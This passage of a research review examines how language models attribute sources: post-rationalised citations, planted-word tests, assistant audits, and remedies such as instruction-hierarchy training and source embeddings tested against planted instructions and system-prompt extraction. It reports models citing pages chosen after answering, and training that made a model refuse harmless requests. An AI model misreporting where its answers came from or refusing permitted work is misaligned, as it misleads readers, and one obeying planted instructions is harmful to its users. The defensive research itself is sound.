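The experimenters would then ask the model for its source, allowing "both" as an answer, and focus on the wrong answers. If models judge the source by style, they should answer "knowledge" more often when the document sounds like their own writing. If models register the source but don't always use it, a probe should find the right source even when the answer is wrong, and strengthening that signal should correct the answer. If the software is at fault, the errors should appear mainly after the harness has dropped the document and the model has processed the conversation again.

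## Do models name the right source for a claim?

A model with only one document to cite can hardly pick the wrong source. But an assistant that searches the web has to choose among many pages, and readers naturally assume a claim came from the page linked after it.

A citation can mean two things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, set out to separate. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a claim, whether or not the model used it. Contributive attribution identifies a source that caused the model to make the claim. Worledge and colleagues describe both as a set of pairs:

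A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α}

Here z is a piece of the answer, s is a source, v is a score, and α is the lowest score that counts. Corroborative and contributive attribution differ only in how they define v. In corroborative attribution, v is high when the source implies the claim, while in contributive attribution it is high when the answer would have been different without the source.

### A correct citation that misreports where the answer came from

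Suppose someone asks an assistant for the capital of Germany, and a search returns one page that says the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife. The assistant answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cites the first page because it agrees. A reader who follows the link will find support for the claim, but the citation misreports where the assistant got the answer, which would have been the same if the page had been blank. Citing the nightlife page would also misreport the source, and it wouldn't support the claim, because the page doesn't say Berlin is the capital.

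The example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024). They call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to make the claim. They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers first and finds a matching page afterwards.

Someone who asks for the capital of Germany has little reason to care whether the assistant based its answer on the cited page or found the page afterward. This matters more for a question about drug interactions, where a reader may assume that the assistant weighed the study it cites. A page chosen because it agrees with the answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the assistant may have passed over pages that disagreed.

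### Planting words in the wrong passage

A faithful citation and a post-rationalised one can look identical, so researchers have to change the passages and see how the model's citations change. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages. Then they copied a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again.

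A phrase on its own doesn't support any claim, so the model had no good reason to cite the altered passage for it. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article on Ledger was still there.

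The table shows how many percentage points the planted words added to the share of claims for which the model cited the altered passage. The first three question sets use passages from Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses passages from other web pages.

| Questions | Words planted in a relevant passage | Words planted in an unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
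| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

These rates are well below the 57% for Command R+. The two studies used different models and chose the planted words differently. Khan and Bhuyan also counted all answers instead of only those that repeated the phrase.

The control mattered most when the model had already cited the altered passage for another sentence. When any citation of that passage counted, the model cited it 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had picked passages that it already cited. The 79% to 90% rate with the planted words was therefore not evidence that they had misled the model. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

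The test shows that a model's citation can depend on a passage's wording, but not that its answer came from memory. The model may have read the article on Ledger both times and only attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the words of the claim are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. They didn't check by hand how often such a citation was reasonable.

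Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to help it cite the right source. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained this way from the same Qwen model. On every set of questions, the agents stayed within five points of the original model. The only significant difference was that one agent did worse on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%). The reward mostly depended on the final answer and never on the citation, so there was no reason for citations to improve. The researchers had turned off the agents' own searches, and the agents might behave differently with search on.

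### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas and colleagues come closer to measuring post-rationalisation with their altered passages, because an answer that keeps the original value probably came from the model's memory. The table shows how often the four larger models they tested gave such answers and how often they attached a citation anyway.

| Model | Answers from memory | Cited, when from memory | Cited, when from the passages |
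|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The models added citations about equally often in both cases. For example, when asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B correctly dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, although the researchers had changed the date to 1952.

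The rates depend on how the test is designed as well as on how plausible the false dates are. An earlier version of the test gave 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, more than double the corrected figure, because the researchers had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could read "2016" in a title and appear to have remembered it.

The usual way to check citations is to have another model judge whether the cited passage supports the claim. In this test, such checks were no better than chance at finding the answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect these checks to miss post-rationalisation in ordinary use, where the citation can be correct, as in the Berlin example. But it can't explain this result, because none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its answers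 from memory contained the value it gave. The checker should have rejected those citations, but it apparently overlooked the changed number.

### How one model decides whether to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", with a one-sentence document that either contained the answer or stated an irrelevant fact. They then copied hidden states from one run into the other and measured how far the model's behaviour moved:

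score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. "Relevant" and "irrelevant" refer to the two original runs, and "patched" to the run with the copied state. A score of 1 means the copied state restored the citation completely.

Although the question was worded the same in both runs, copying the hidden state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model marks a name in the question if the document also contains it, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. The hidden state at the answer mattered less than they expected. The citation may therefore come from a shallow process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

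In Llama, citations seem to depend at least partly on the mere presence of a relevant document. This may clarify the stored trace that Afendulev and colleagues found, which could indicate either that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was present.

The evidence isn't strong, though. The irrelevant documents were apparently about other subjects, so the model only needed to compare names. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would have been a harder test. The main experiment also had only one document, so the model had to decide whether to cite, not which page to cite.

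### Invented sources, unsupported claims and misattributed quotations

Most readers can't judge faithfulness because they can only check whether the source exists and says what the assistant claims. The examples in the first two rows of the table come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that journalists found in assistants' answers. The last example is hypothetical.

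| Error | Example | What the reader finds |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | ChatGPT links to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040" | No such article |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Gemini cites the White House for US tariffs on "fentanyl-related items" | A page that gives fentanyl trafficking as the reason for the tariffs |
| Real quotation, wrong speaker | An assistant credits a minister's words to a critic quoted in the same article | The exact words, spoken by the minister |

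A misattributed quotation is the easiest error to miss, because searching the page for the quoted words finds them. The same error occurs in summaries of meetings. Figures on quotations often don't include it. In the BBC's first study of assistants, in early 2025, 13% of the quotations taken from BBC articles were altered or weren't in the article cited, according to Nieman Lab. That figure doesn't cover accurate quotations attributed to the wrong person.

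A reference can also be partly real and partly invented. In May 2025, lawyers defending Anthropic in a copyright case said they had used Claude to format a reference to a real journal article in an April filing. The link was correct, but Claude had supplied a false title and authors, and the lawyers missed the error when they checked. Readers could find the article through the link but not by searching for the title.

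### Audits of assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) carried out with the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

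They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Gemini accounted for many of the sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In one answer, Gemini named Radio France as its source but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

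The 31% includes answers that gave no source at all, so it is not a rate of misattribution. The questions also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led them to credit the broadcaster with things they had found elsewhere. Assistants were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had fallen from 51% to 37% since its first study. The companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, but the EBU was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

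Two other audits from 2025 found high error rates. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. In medicine, a study using an automatic checker called SourceCheckup found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited.

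Newer assistants seldom invent sources when they can search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts invented citations at 1% to 2%. Unsupported claims are much more common. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They opened each link and had a model judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the results for five of the models.

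| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly every link the models gave led to a real page, usually on the right topic, but for some models the page supported the claim less than half the time. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and stayed on topic.

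The figures in the last column may be too low. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, and the judge marked a claim as unsupported when the judge was unsure. For the check on topic, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the check on support, the judge would have missed anything further down. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures from an earlier test, from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The judge is less likely to explain the decline with more searching, because it presumably worked the same way throughout.

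### Sources that disappear between agents

Research systems often divide the work among several agents. One searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report, often without seeing the original pages. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three such systems and compared each agent's sentences only with what that agent had received. This method distinguishes an agent that loses a source from one that never received it.

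Agents that handled one document at a time were the most reliable, with errors in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of its sampled sentences. An agent with only one document can't credit the wrong one, though summarising a single document is also easier in other ways.

Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. In about 31% of the orchestrator's errors, its input didn't fully support what it wrote. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a source or using a note that arrived without one. If a note has no source attached, the orchestrator can't name one, even if it copies the note perfectly. This only partly supports the view that the surrounding software loses the source, because in these systems another model usually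 drops the citation. The automatic judge agreed with people on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Naming a source with no document to hand

A model without search has only its training to go on. Ordinary training rewards it for predicting each token x_t of a text from the tokens before it, by lowering this quantity:

L = −Σ_t log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

A page's address or author affects the training loss L only if it appears in the text, so training doesn't push the model to learn a source that the text leaves out. This differs from source amnesia in people, because a person with source amnesia usually did experience the lesson or quiz show and has since forgotten that the fact came from there, while the model never had a record of the source.

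Models can learn sources that texts name, but they do this poorly for obscure material. In a test called CiteME, models read a passage from a scientific paper and have to name the other paper it refers to. Onweller and colleagues report that language models got 4% to 18% right, while CiteGuard, a later system that can look papers up, got 68%.

Training can also supply the missing record. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues gave every training document a unique identifier. If the identifier comes after the text, training adds a term to the sum:

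L′ = L − log P(identifier | text)

The model does better if it connects a document's content with its identifier. A second stage of training teaches it to answer questions and give the identifier of the document the answer came from.

The researchers used only some of the documents in this second stage and tested the model on the others. Otherwise, the model could have passed by memorising which identifier goes with which question. It could name documents it had seen only in the first stage, so it had connected facts with their sources during ordinary training on the text. But the documents were artificial, and the method worked well only when the training data presented the same facts in varied forms.

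A 2025 successor, *Cite Pretrain*, found that adding an identifier to real documents helped models recall exact wording but not paraphrased facts. Also training the models on questions that led from a fact to its source and from a source to its facts gave better results.

Even a correct identifier may not be faithful. A model trained this way could answer from what it learned from a hundred documents and then give the identifier that best fits the answer, just as the assistant in the Berlin example chose a page.

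### Tracing an answer to its training text

Another approach searches the model's training data without changing the model. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, finds long stretches of a reply that appear word for word in that data. An exact match shows that the model could have learned the words from that text, but not that it did, because the same sentence may appear on thousands of pages, or the model may have put together a common phrase on its own.

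Other methods, known as contributive attribution, estimate how much a reply would change if a given document had not been in the training data. Worledge and colleagues warn that these methods can pick out documents unrelated to what the reply says. A document that matches the reply may also have had no influence on it, so a lawyer who wants to know where a clause in a generated contract came from would need evidence of both matching text and influence.

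Worledge and colleagues suggest identifying memorisation by checking both that a training text exactly matches the output and that it strongly influenced the output. Such memorisation is the nearest thing in a model to cryptomnesia. The Lisbon workshop slogan, which was nearly identical to a published one, would be a looser case because a test for exact matches might miss it.

The comparison with cryptomnesia leaves out the belief that the words are one's own. When G. showed Llama-3.1-70B famous texts, such as passages from Shakespeare, it almost never claimed to have written them. A model that reproduces a famous line without credit may therefore still be able to name its author, which would make this a failure to mention the source rather than cryptomnesia. Brown and Murphy also told their participants to give new answers, while a user who asks for a slogan may not have asked for an original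 one. A closer test would be to ask a model for original slogans, search the training text for matches, and ask the model whether each matching slogan was new. Answers of yes would make the likeness to cryptomnesia much stronger.

### What would separate the explanations

The idea that models judge a source by how text sounds must be broadened slightly to cover citations, where the clue is shared words or names rather than style. It then explains why a citation moves to a cartoon when someone plants four words there. Some models can report, when asked, whether an answer came from a document, which fits the idea that models register the source without using it. But nobody has shown that models still have this information when a citation is wrong. Lost sources explain many of the errors in research systems with several agents, but they can't explain the results of the planting tests, because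 every passage in those tests reached the model intact with its number.

A single experiment could test all of this with invented facts, so that experimenters know exactly what a model has learned. One passage would state a fact in unusual wording. A second would cover the same subject and use words likely to appear in the model's answer, but would not state the fact. A model that has never met the fact must take it from the first passage, so if it cites the second, it is choosing its source by matching words. The experimenters would also teach the fact to a copy of the model and give that copy only the second passage. The copy can answer only from memory, so it should cite nothing.

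For each wrong citation, researchers could ask the model where its answer came from and look for the kind of trace that Afendulev and colleagues found. If the trace showed the right origin while the citation named the wrong passage, the model would have had information about the right source but not used it in the citation. Finally, they could count how many more errors appear when another model summarises the passages first.

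## Which remedies work, and what that says about the cause

Each of the three explanations implies a different remedy. If models infer the source of text from how it sounds, they need a stronger marker of where it came from. If they register the source but don't always use it, they need to be steered to use it. If the surrounding software loses the source, changing the model can't recover it, so the software has to keep a better record. A remedy's success supports the corresponding explanation only if the remedy would have failed under the other two.

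### Training models to rank roles

The best-known remedy of the first kind is to train a model to treat some roles as more authoritative than others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that system messages should outrank users' messages, which should outrank text from tools.

Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. For instructions that fit together, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, spread the parts over different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The model then got 63% better at keeping its system message secret. It also got over 30% better at resisting attempts to talk it out of its safety rules, even though the training data didn't cover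 such attempts. But the training also made it sometimes refuse harmless requests.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a successor. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking by going through the roles in order: system, developer (whoever builds the application), user, tool. Let B_{i−1} be the set of replies that the higher roles still allow, and C_i the set that satisfies role i. Then:

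B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if any reply remains

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

If the system message requires prices in euros, a user can narrow the acceptable replies further by asking for a short answer. But if the user asks for prices only in dollars, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore that request.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on easy tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a PIN, while a second model kept searching for messages that would make it fail. Some tasks included requests that only looked forbidden. For example, a password might be labelled as not confidential, so a model that refused whenever a password came up would score lower.

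| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

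Ye and colleagues argue that defences like this memorise familiar attacks, which would leave a model vulnerable to new ones. The fifth row is evidence against the strong form of that claim. The attackers were 127 paid people who revised their attacks between attempts and made more attempts against the trained model. However, when the researchers trained another model to attack GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

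The fourth row is odd if the training taught the model to recognise roles in general. The style view could explain it, since system and developer messages both sound like rules from whoever runs the service. Alternatively, the training may have contained few conflicts of this kind.

All of these tests measure obedience, so they don't show whether the model got better at identifying the source. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving one sentence between roles, and a GPT-3.5 model trained on data built with the 2024 method barely reacted. Guo and colleagues' tasks vary what a rule permits, which detects blanket refusal, but they don't move the same sentence between roles. GPT-5-Mini may have become better at telling who is speaking, or only more careful about instructions meant to cancel a rule.

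The gain also depends on what the training covered. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) reports on a small model that learned to handle instructions inside emails. Most of the skill carried over to other material, such as medical text and software documentation, where the model scored 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a version trained on every kind of material.

Ranking also can't separate Priya from Tom, who have the same authority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, where earlier published recipes stop at three or four, but two equal users would still share a level. Another problem is that ranking makes the harness's mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to respect privileged tags gives more influence to whatever the harness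 puts inside them. When Claude Code labelled automatic messages as keyboard input, a model that gave more weight to the user tag would have been easier to mislead.

### Marking every token

Role tags may be too faint a signal for a long document, so two proposals mark every token instead. Before its first layer, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends only on the source:

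input = e(token) + s(source)

During fine-tuning, the model learns four lists s, one for each source: the system, the user, outside data and the model's own output. *ASIDE* uses a fixed rule instead of learned lists. It leaves instruction embeddings unchanged and rotates data embeddings by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and replacing (a, b) with (−b, a). The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, so words with similar meanings stay close together.

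Wu and colleagues tested source embeddings on Llama-2-13B by planting stray instructions in the data. The model resisted 51% of them with ordinary delimiters and 66% with source embeddings. After training on planted instructions as well, it resisted 99% with delimiters and nearly 100% with source embeddings, but these test instructions closely resembled the training examples. When the researchers put planted text at the beginning of the data as well as the end, the scores fell to 83% and 90%. Source embeddings therefore reduced the drop on unfamiliar text from about 16 percentage points to about 10.

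A later comparison is less favourable. *ASIDE* trained six models on ordinary tasks only, then ran the same kinds of attack on them. The table shows how often each model followed the planted instruction in the unfamiliar set, so lower is better.

| Model | Standard | Source embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 47.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.6% | 54.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 53.2% | 47.3% |
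| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2% | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 54.3% | 7.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 55.8% | 10.8% |

Source embeddings did worse than the standard design in four of the six models and better in Qwen2.5 7B. They made almost no difference in Llama 2 13B, where Wu and colleagues had found a clear gain. The standard models in this comparison also had a prompt explaining which part was which, so source embeddings may have had less to add. Rotation lowered the average from 45% to 36%, but nearly all of that drop came from the last two models, and the results for the standard Qwen3 model varied widely between runs. On the standard test of separating instructions from data, rotation helped all six models, by 12 to 44 percentage points.

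In one experiment, researchers removed the mark from the planted text by giving it ordinary embeddings instead of rotated ones. With nothing else changed, the model followed the text almost twice as often. This is good evidence for one part of the style view, that weak marks contribute to the problem.

The same work also contains evidence for the second view. In the standard models, a probe could reliably tell instructions from data after several layers, so these models apparently encoded the difference but often followed the planted text anyway. Rotation makes the information available from the first layer, perhaps before the model starts treating the text as a request, and keeps it clearer in later layers. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between instruction text and user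 text was greatest at layer 8, out of five layers measured, and shrank towards the output. The two sets of text came from different collections, so some of that difference may be due to style.

Wang and colleagues strengthened a signal that models already have, the position numbers, by leaving a gap between the system message and the user's text. If the system message ends at position k, the user's text starts at k + 1 + d, with d set to 256 or 512. For Llama-3-8B, the gap raised resistance to one set of attacks, which tried to extract the system message, from 33% to 62%. Resistance to another set, which tried to make the model grant access, rose only from 33% to 37%. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance more, to 96% and 72%, but left the model relying on whatever came first. The position gap reduced that reliance too.

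All of this work tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on single exchanges. The software also needs the role of every token in advance. It usually has this for an email that a tool returns, but not for a chat message in which someone pastes a paragraph and types a remark below it.

### Asking where it came from

If a model has registered where a claim came from, the easiest remedy is to ask it about the source. In a 1989 experiment on people, Lindsay and Johnson showed participants a picture of an office and then had them read a description of it, which for some participants mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. One group then took an ordinary recognition test, saying yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The other group said whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

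When asked yes-or-no questions, people who had read the misleading description wrongly said yes to the suggested objects more often than people who hadn't. This effect disappeared in the group asked about the source. The participants evidently still had information about the source, but they could answer the yes-or-no question from familiarity alone. Asking about the source doesn't always prevent the error, since participants in later experiments by Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane still claimed to have seen suggested details when asked for the source.

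No one seems to have published an equivalent experiment on language models. It would give a model a transcript and then a summary containing a few invented details. One set of runs would ask whether a particular speaker had said a certain thing, and a second would ask whether it came from the transcript, the summary, both or neither. A third set should tell the model to reread everything without mentioning sources, because any prompt that makes a model look again might help. Performance should again be measured with d′.

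The most closely related results are mixed. Panthi and colleagues had good results from telling models to respect the markers around pasted text, but when Wang, Mahajan and colleagues warned models about tampering, the warnings also led to false alarms. Asking speech models to tag the speakers helped only after training, as with A2R. A prompt seems to help when the boundary is clear and the model only has to respect it, but the model may need training if it has to work out the source.

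### Pushing a model towards the document

Some methods make a model rely on its context without asking it anything. In 2023 Shi and colleagues proposed context-aware decoding, which runs the model twice for each word, once with the document and once without:

score(word) = P(word | document)^(1+α) / P(word | no document)^α

The method then rescales the scores to sum to 1. A larger α gives the document more weight. Suppose a model with access to the document gives the document's answer a probability of 0.4 and the answer learned in training 0.6. Without the document, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 1, the scores are 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 and 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Rescaling raises the probability of the document's answer from 0.4 to 0.8.

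This roughly doubles the computation required, and it makes the model favour a document whether the document is true or false. It also changes which source the model uses without helping the model report which one it used. Newer models need the method less, since those that Jeripity Venkata tested usually followed a document anyway when given only one.

Afendulev and colleagues acted on the same choice from inside the model by steering its hidden states. This remedy is impractical for most people because it requires access to the model's internals and someone has to decide in advance which source is right.

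### A memory that keeps the speaker

No remedy so far helps when the speaker's name is lost before the model reads the text. SpeakerMem-R1, a memory system that Zheng and colleagues released in September 2026, is designed to prevent that loss. It keeps two stores. The first records every message word for word with its speaker, time and channel, without using a language model. The second holds short derived records, each with a source (who said it), an owner (whom it concerns) and a pointer to the original messages.

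In the Lisbon example, Priya's wish to start at eight and Tom's wish to start no earlier than ten would be stored as records with different owners, so neither would replace the other. If Priya later changed her mind, the system would add a new record and link it to the old one instead of deleting it. To answer a question about what everyone wants, the system would go through the list of participants one by one, so it wouldn't leave out someone who had said little.

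The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests of group conversations. The second column of figures gives the best result from any other memory or search method.

| Test | Model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best alternative | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9 | 44.6 (BM25) | too long |
| GroupMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 42.7 | 46.2 (BM25) | too long |
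| SocialMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.9 | 56.8 (A-Mem) | 69.4 |
| SocialMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4 | 61.3 (HippoRAG) | 71.3 |
| EverMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9 | 52.5 (BM25) | too long |
| EverMemBench | GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0 | 57.6 (HippoRAG) | too long |

The system beat the alternatives in five of the six comparisons, by 2 to 9 points, and lost the other to plain keyword search. A version without a second search round did better on SocialMemBench with DeepSeek (69.2), apparently because the extra search added redundant evidence.

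These gains can't all come from recording who spoke. SpeakerMem-R1 also stores the original wording and searches differently, and the other systems could keep speakers' names where their design allowed it. Removing either of its two stores lowered accuracy on all three tests, so both contribute, but this doesn't show how much the names alone help. A cleaner experiment, still missing, would add only the names to another system's stored facts.

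The system used about 9,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for Mem0 and 1,300 for keyword search. Most of its tokens went into building the memory, so the average per question falls as people ask more questions. It also assumes that messages arrive with correct speaker labels, which is usually true of text chats but often not of recorded meetings.

### Letting people correct the labels

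*Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets participants fix wrong speaker labels during a meeting. The system shows a short running summary of who said what. If the summary attributes Rosa's point to Sara, someone can say so aloud. A language model then finds the mislabeled words and corrects the label, and the system saves that audio as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

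When this was tested on 16 recorded meetings, with a language model playing the participants, the share of speech credited to the wrong person fell from 22.1% to 10.4%.

| Version | Speech credited to the wrong person |
|---|---|
| Original system | 22.1% |
| Splitting segments that mix several voices, with no feedback | 17.3% |
| The same, with corrected labels | 17.7% |
| The same, with new voice samples only | 12.6% |
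| The same, with both | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels alone had no measurable effect. The improvement came mainly from the voice samples, which let the system recognise the same person later. A correction therefore helps far more when it improves how the system assigns names than when it fixes a single line.

In the simulation, someone made a correction every 105 seconds. In a pilot with three of the researchers, the median correction took 18.5 seconds, and corrections took about 8% of the meeting time. The simulated participants were wrong about 20% of the time when the researchers checked them on other meetings. Real participants know what they said, but they may not keep reading the summary.

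### Checking an exact quotation

Once the record is right, software can check a model's answer against it. For every claim about what someone said, the model has to return three things: a speaker s, an exact quotation q and a turn number t. The software then looks up turn t and accepts the claim only if both of these are true:

speaker(t) = s

q appears word for word in text(t)

Suppose Priya writes "The hall holds 80 people" in turn 14, and Tom writes "If we drop the dinner, I could agree to €4,600" in turn 15. The model then drafts a summary with two claims.

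| Claim | What the model returns | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tom said the hall holds 80 | Tom, "The hall holds 80 people", turn 14 | Rejected, because turn 14 is Priya's |
| Tom agreed to pay €4,600 | Tom, "I could agree to €4,600", turn 15 | Accepted, although Tom set a condition |

Searching only for the quoted words would miss the first error. The second passes the check because the quotation is real and attributed to the right speaker, even though the claim is false. Requiring whole sentences would catch this case, since readers would see the condition, but it wouldn't catch a bare "Yes", whose meaning depends on the question before it. Another model could assess whether the quotation supports the claim, but that model would also make mistakes. The check also rejects some correct claims, for example when the model corrects a speaker's grammar inside the quotation marks.

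A match between the quotation and the record shows that the record supports the attribution, so this check is a form of corroborative attribution. The model may have written the claim first and looked for a quotation afterwards, but that matters little to someone who wants to know what Tom said.

Nobody appears to have measured this exact procedure on conversations. The closest test is in *TRACER* (2026), which describes an agent trained to attach a structured source record to the statements in its answers. The agent got 70.9% of answers right when trained on tool use alone and 73.6% when trained with source records, so asking for sources did not make the answers worse. The records scored 70.7% on F1, so many were wrong or missing. That is a good reason to have software do the checking instead of trusting the model's record.

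A quotation can also point to a turn that only repeats an earlier claim. If the assistant wrote "the team wants two rooms" in turn 20, a correct reference to turn 20 doesn't show that the assistant itself had proposed the two rooms earlier. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a way to trace a claim back through earlier turns and tool calls to its origin. The paper tests the method on agents that use tools and leaves ordinary conversation to later work.

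### Costs, gains and causes

The gains below come from different tests, so they show whether each remedy helped and can't rank them.

| Remedy | Best evidence of a gain | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank roles | Robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% | Slightly worse chat replies; can't separate two users |
| Rotating the embeddings of data | Unfamiliar planted instructions followed 36% of the time instead of 45% | Fine-tuning; roles known in advance |
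| Asking for the source first | No direct test | A few extra tokens; possible false alarms |
| Memory keyed to speakers | 2 to 9 points in five of six comparisons, a loss in one | About seven times the tokens of keyword search |
| Correcting labels in a meeting | Wrong speaker from 22.1% to 10.4% of speech | An interruption every minute or two |
| Exact-quotation check | No direct test | Needs the full record; misses quotations out of context |

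The quotation check depends less than the other remedies on which view of the cause is right, because it compares the answer with the record. It works the same way whether the model was misled by style or failed to use information it had registered. If the software has lost the speaker's name, the check can't restore it, but it shows that the name is missing, because the claim has no match in the record.

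Keeping names next to claims, as a speaker-keyed memory does, should also help under all three views. It repairs the lost record, states who spoke for a model that would otherwise rely on style, and places the name nearby for a model that uses distant information poorly. Stronger marks inside the model help under the first two views, but under the third they can do harm by reinforcing a wrong label.

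Asking for the source first is the most selective remedy, so it is the most useful test of the cause. It should help only if the model already has information about the source. A model that infers the source from style would report its guess, and one that never received the name would have nothing to report. Models also usually have no record of where facts learned in training came from, which is why source-aware training has to add one.

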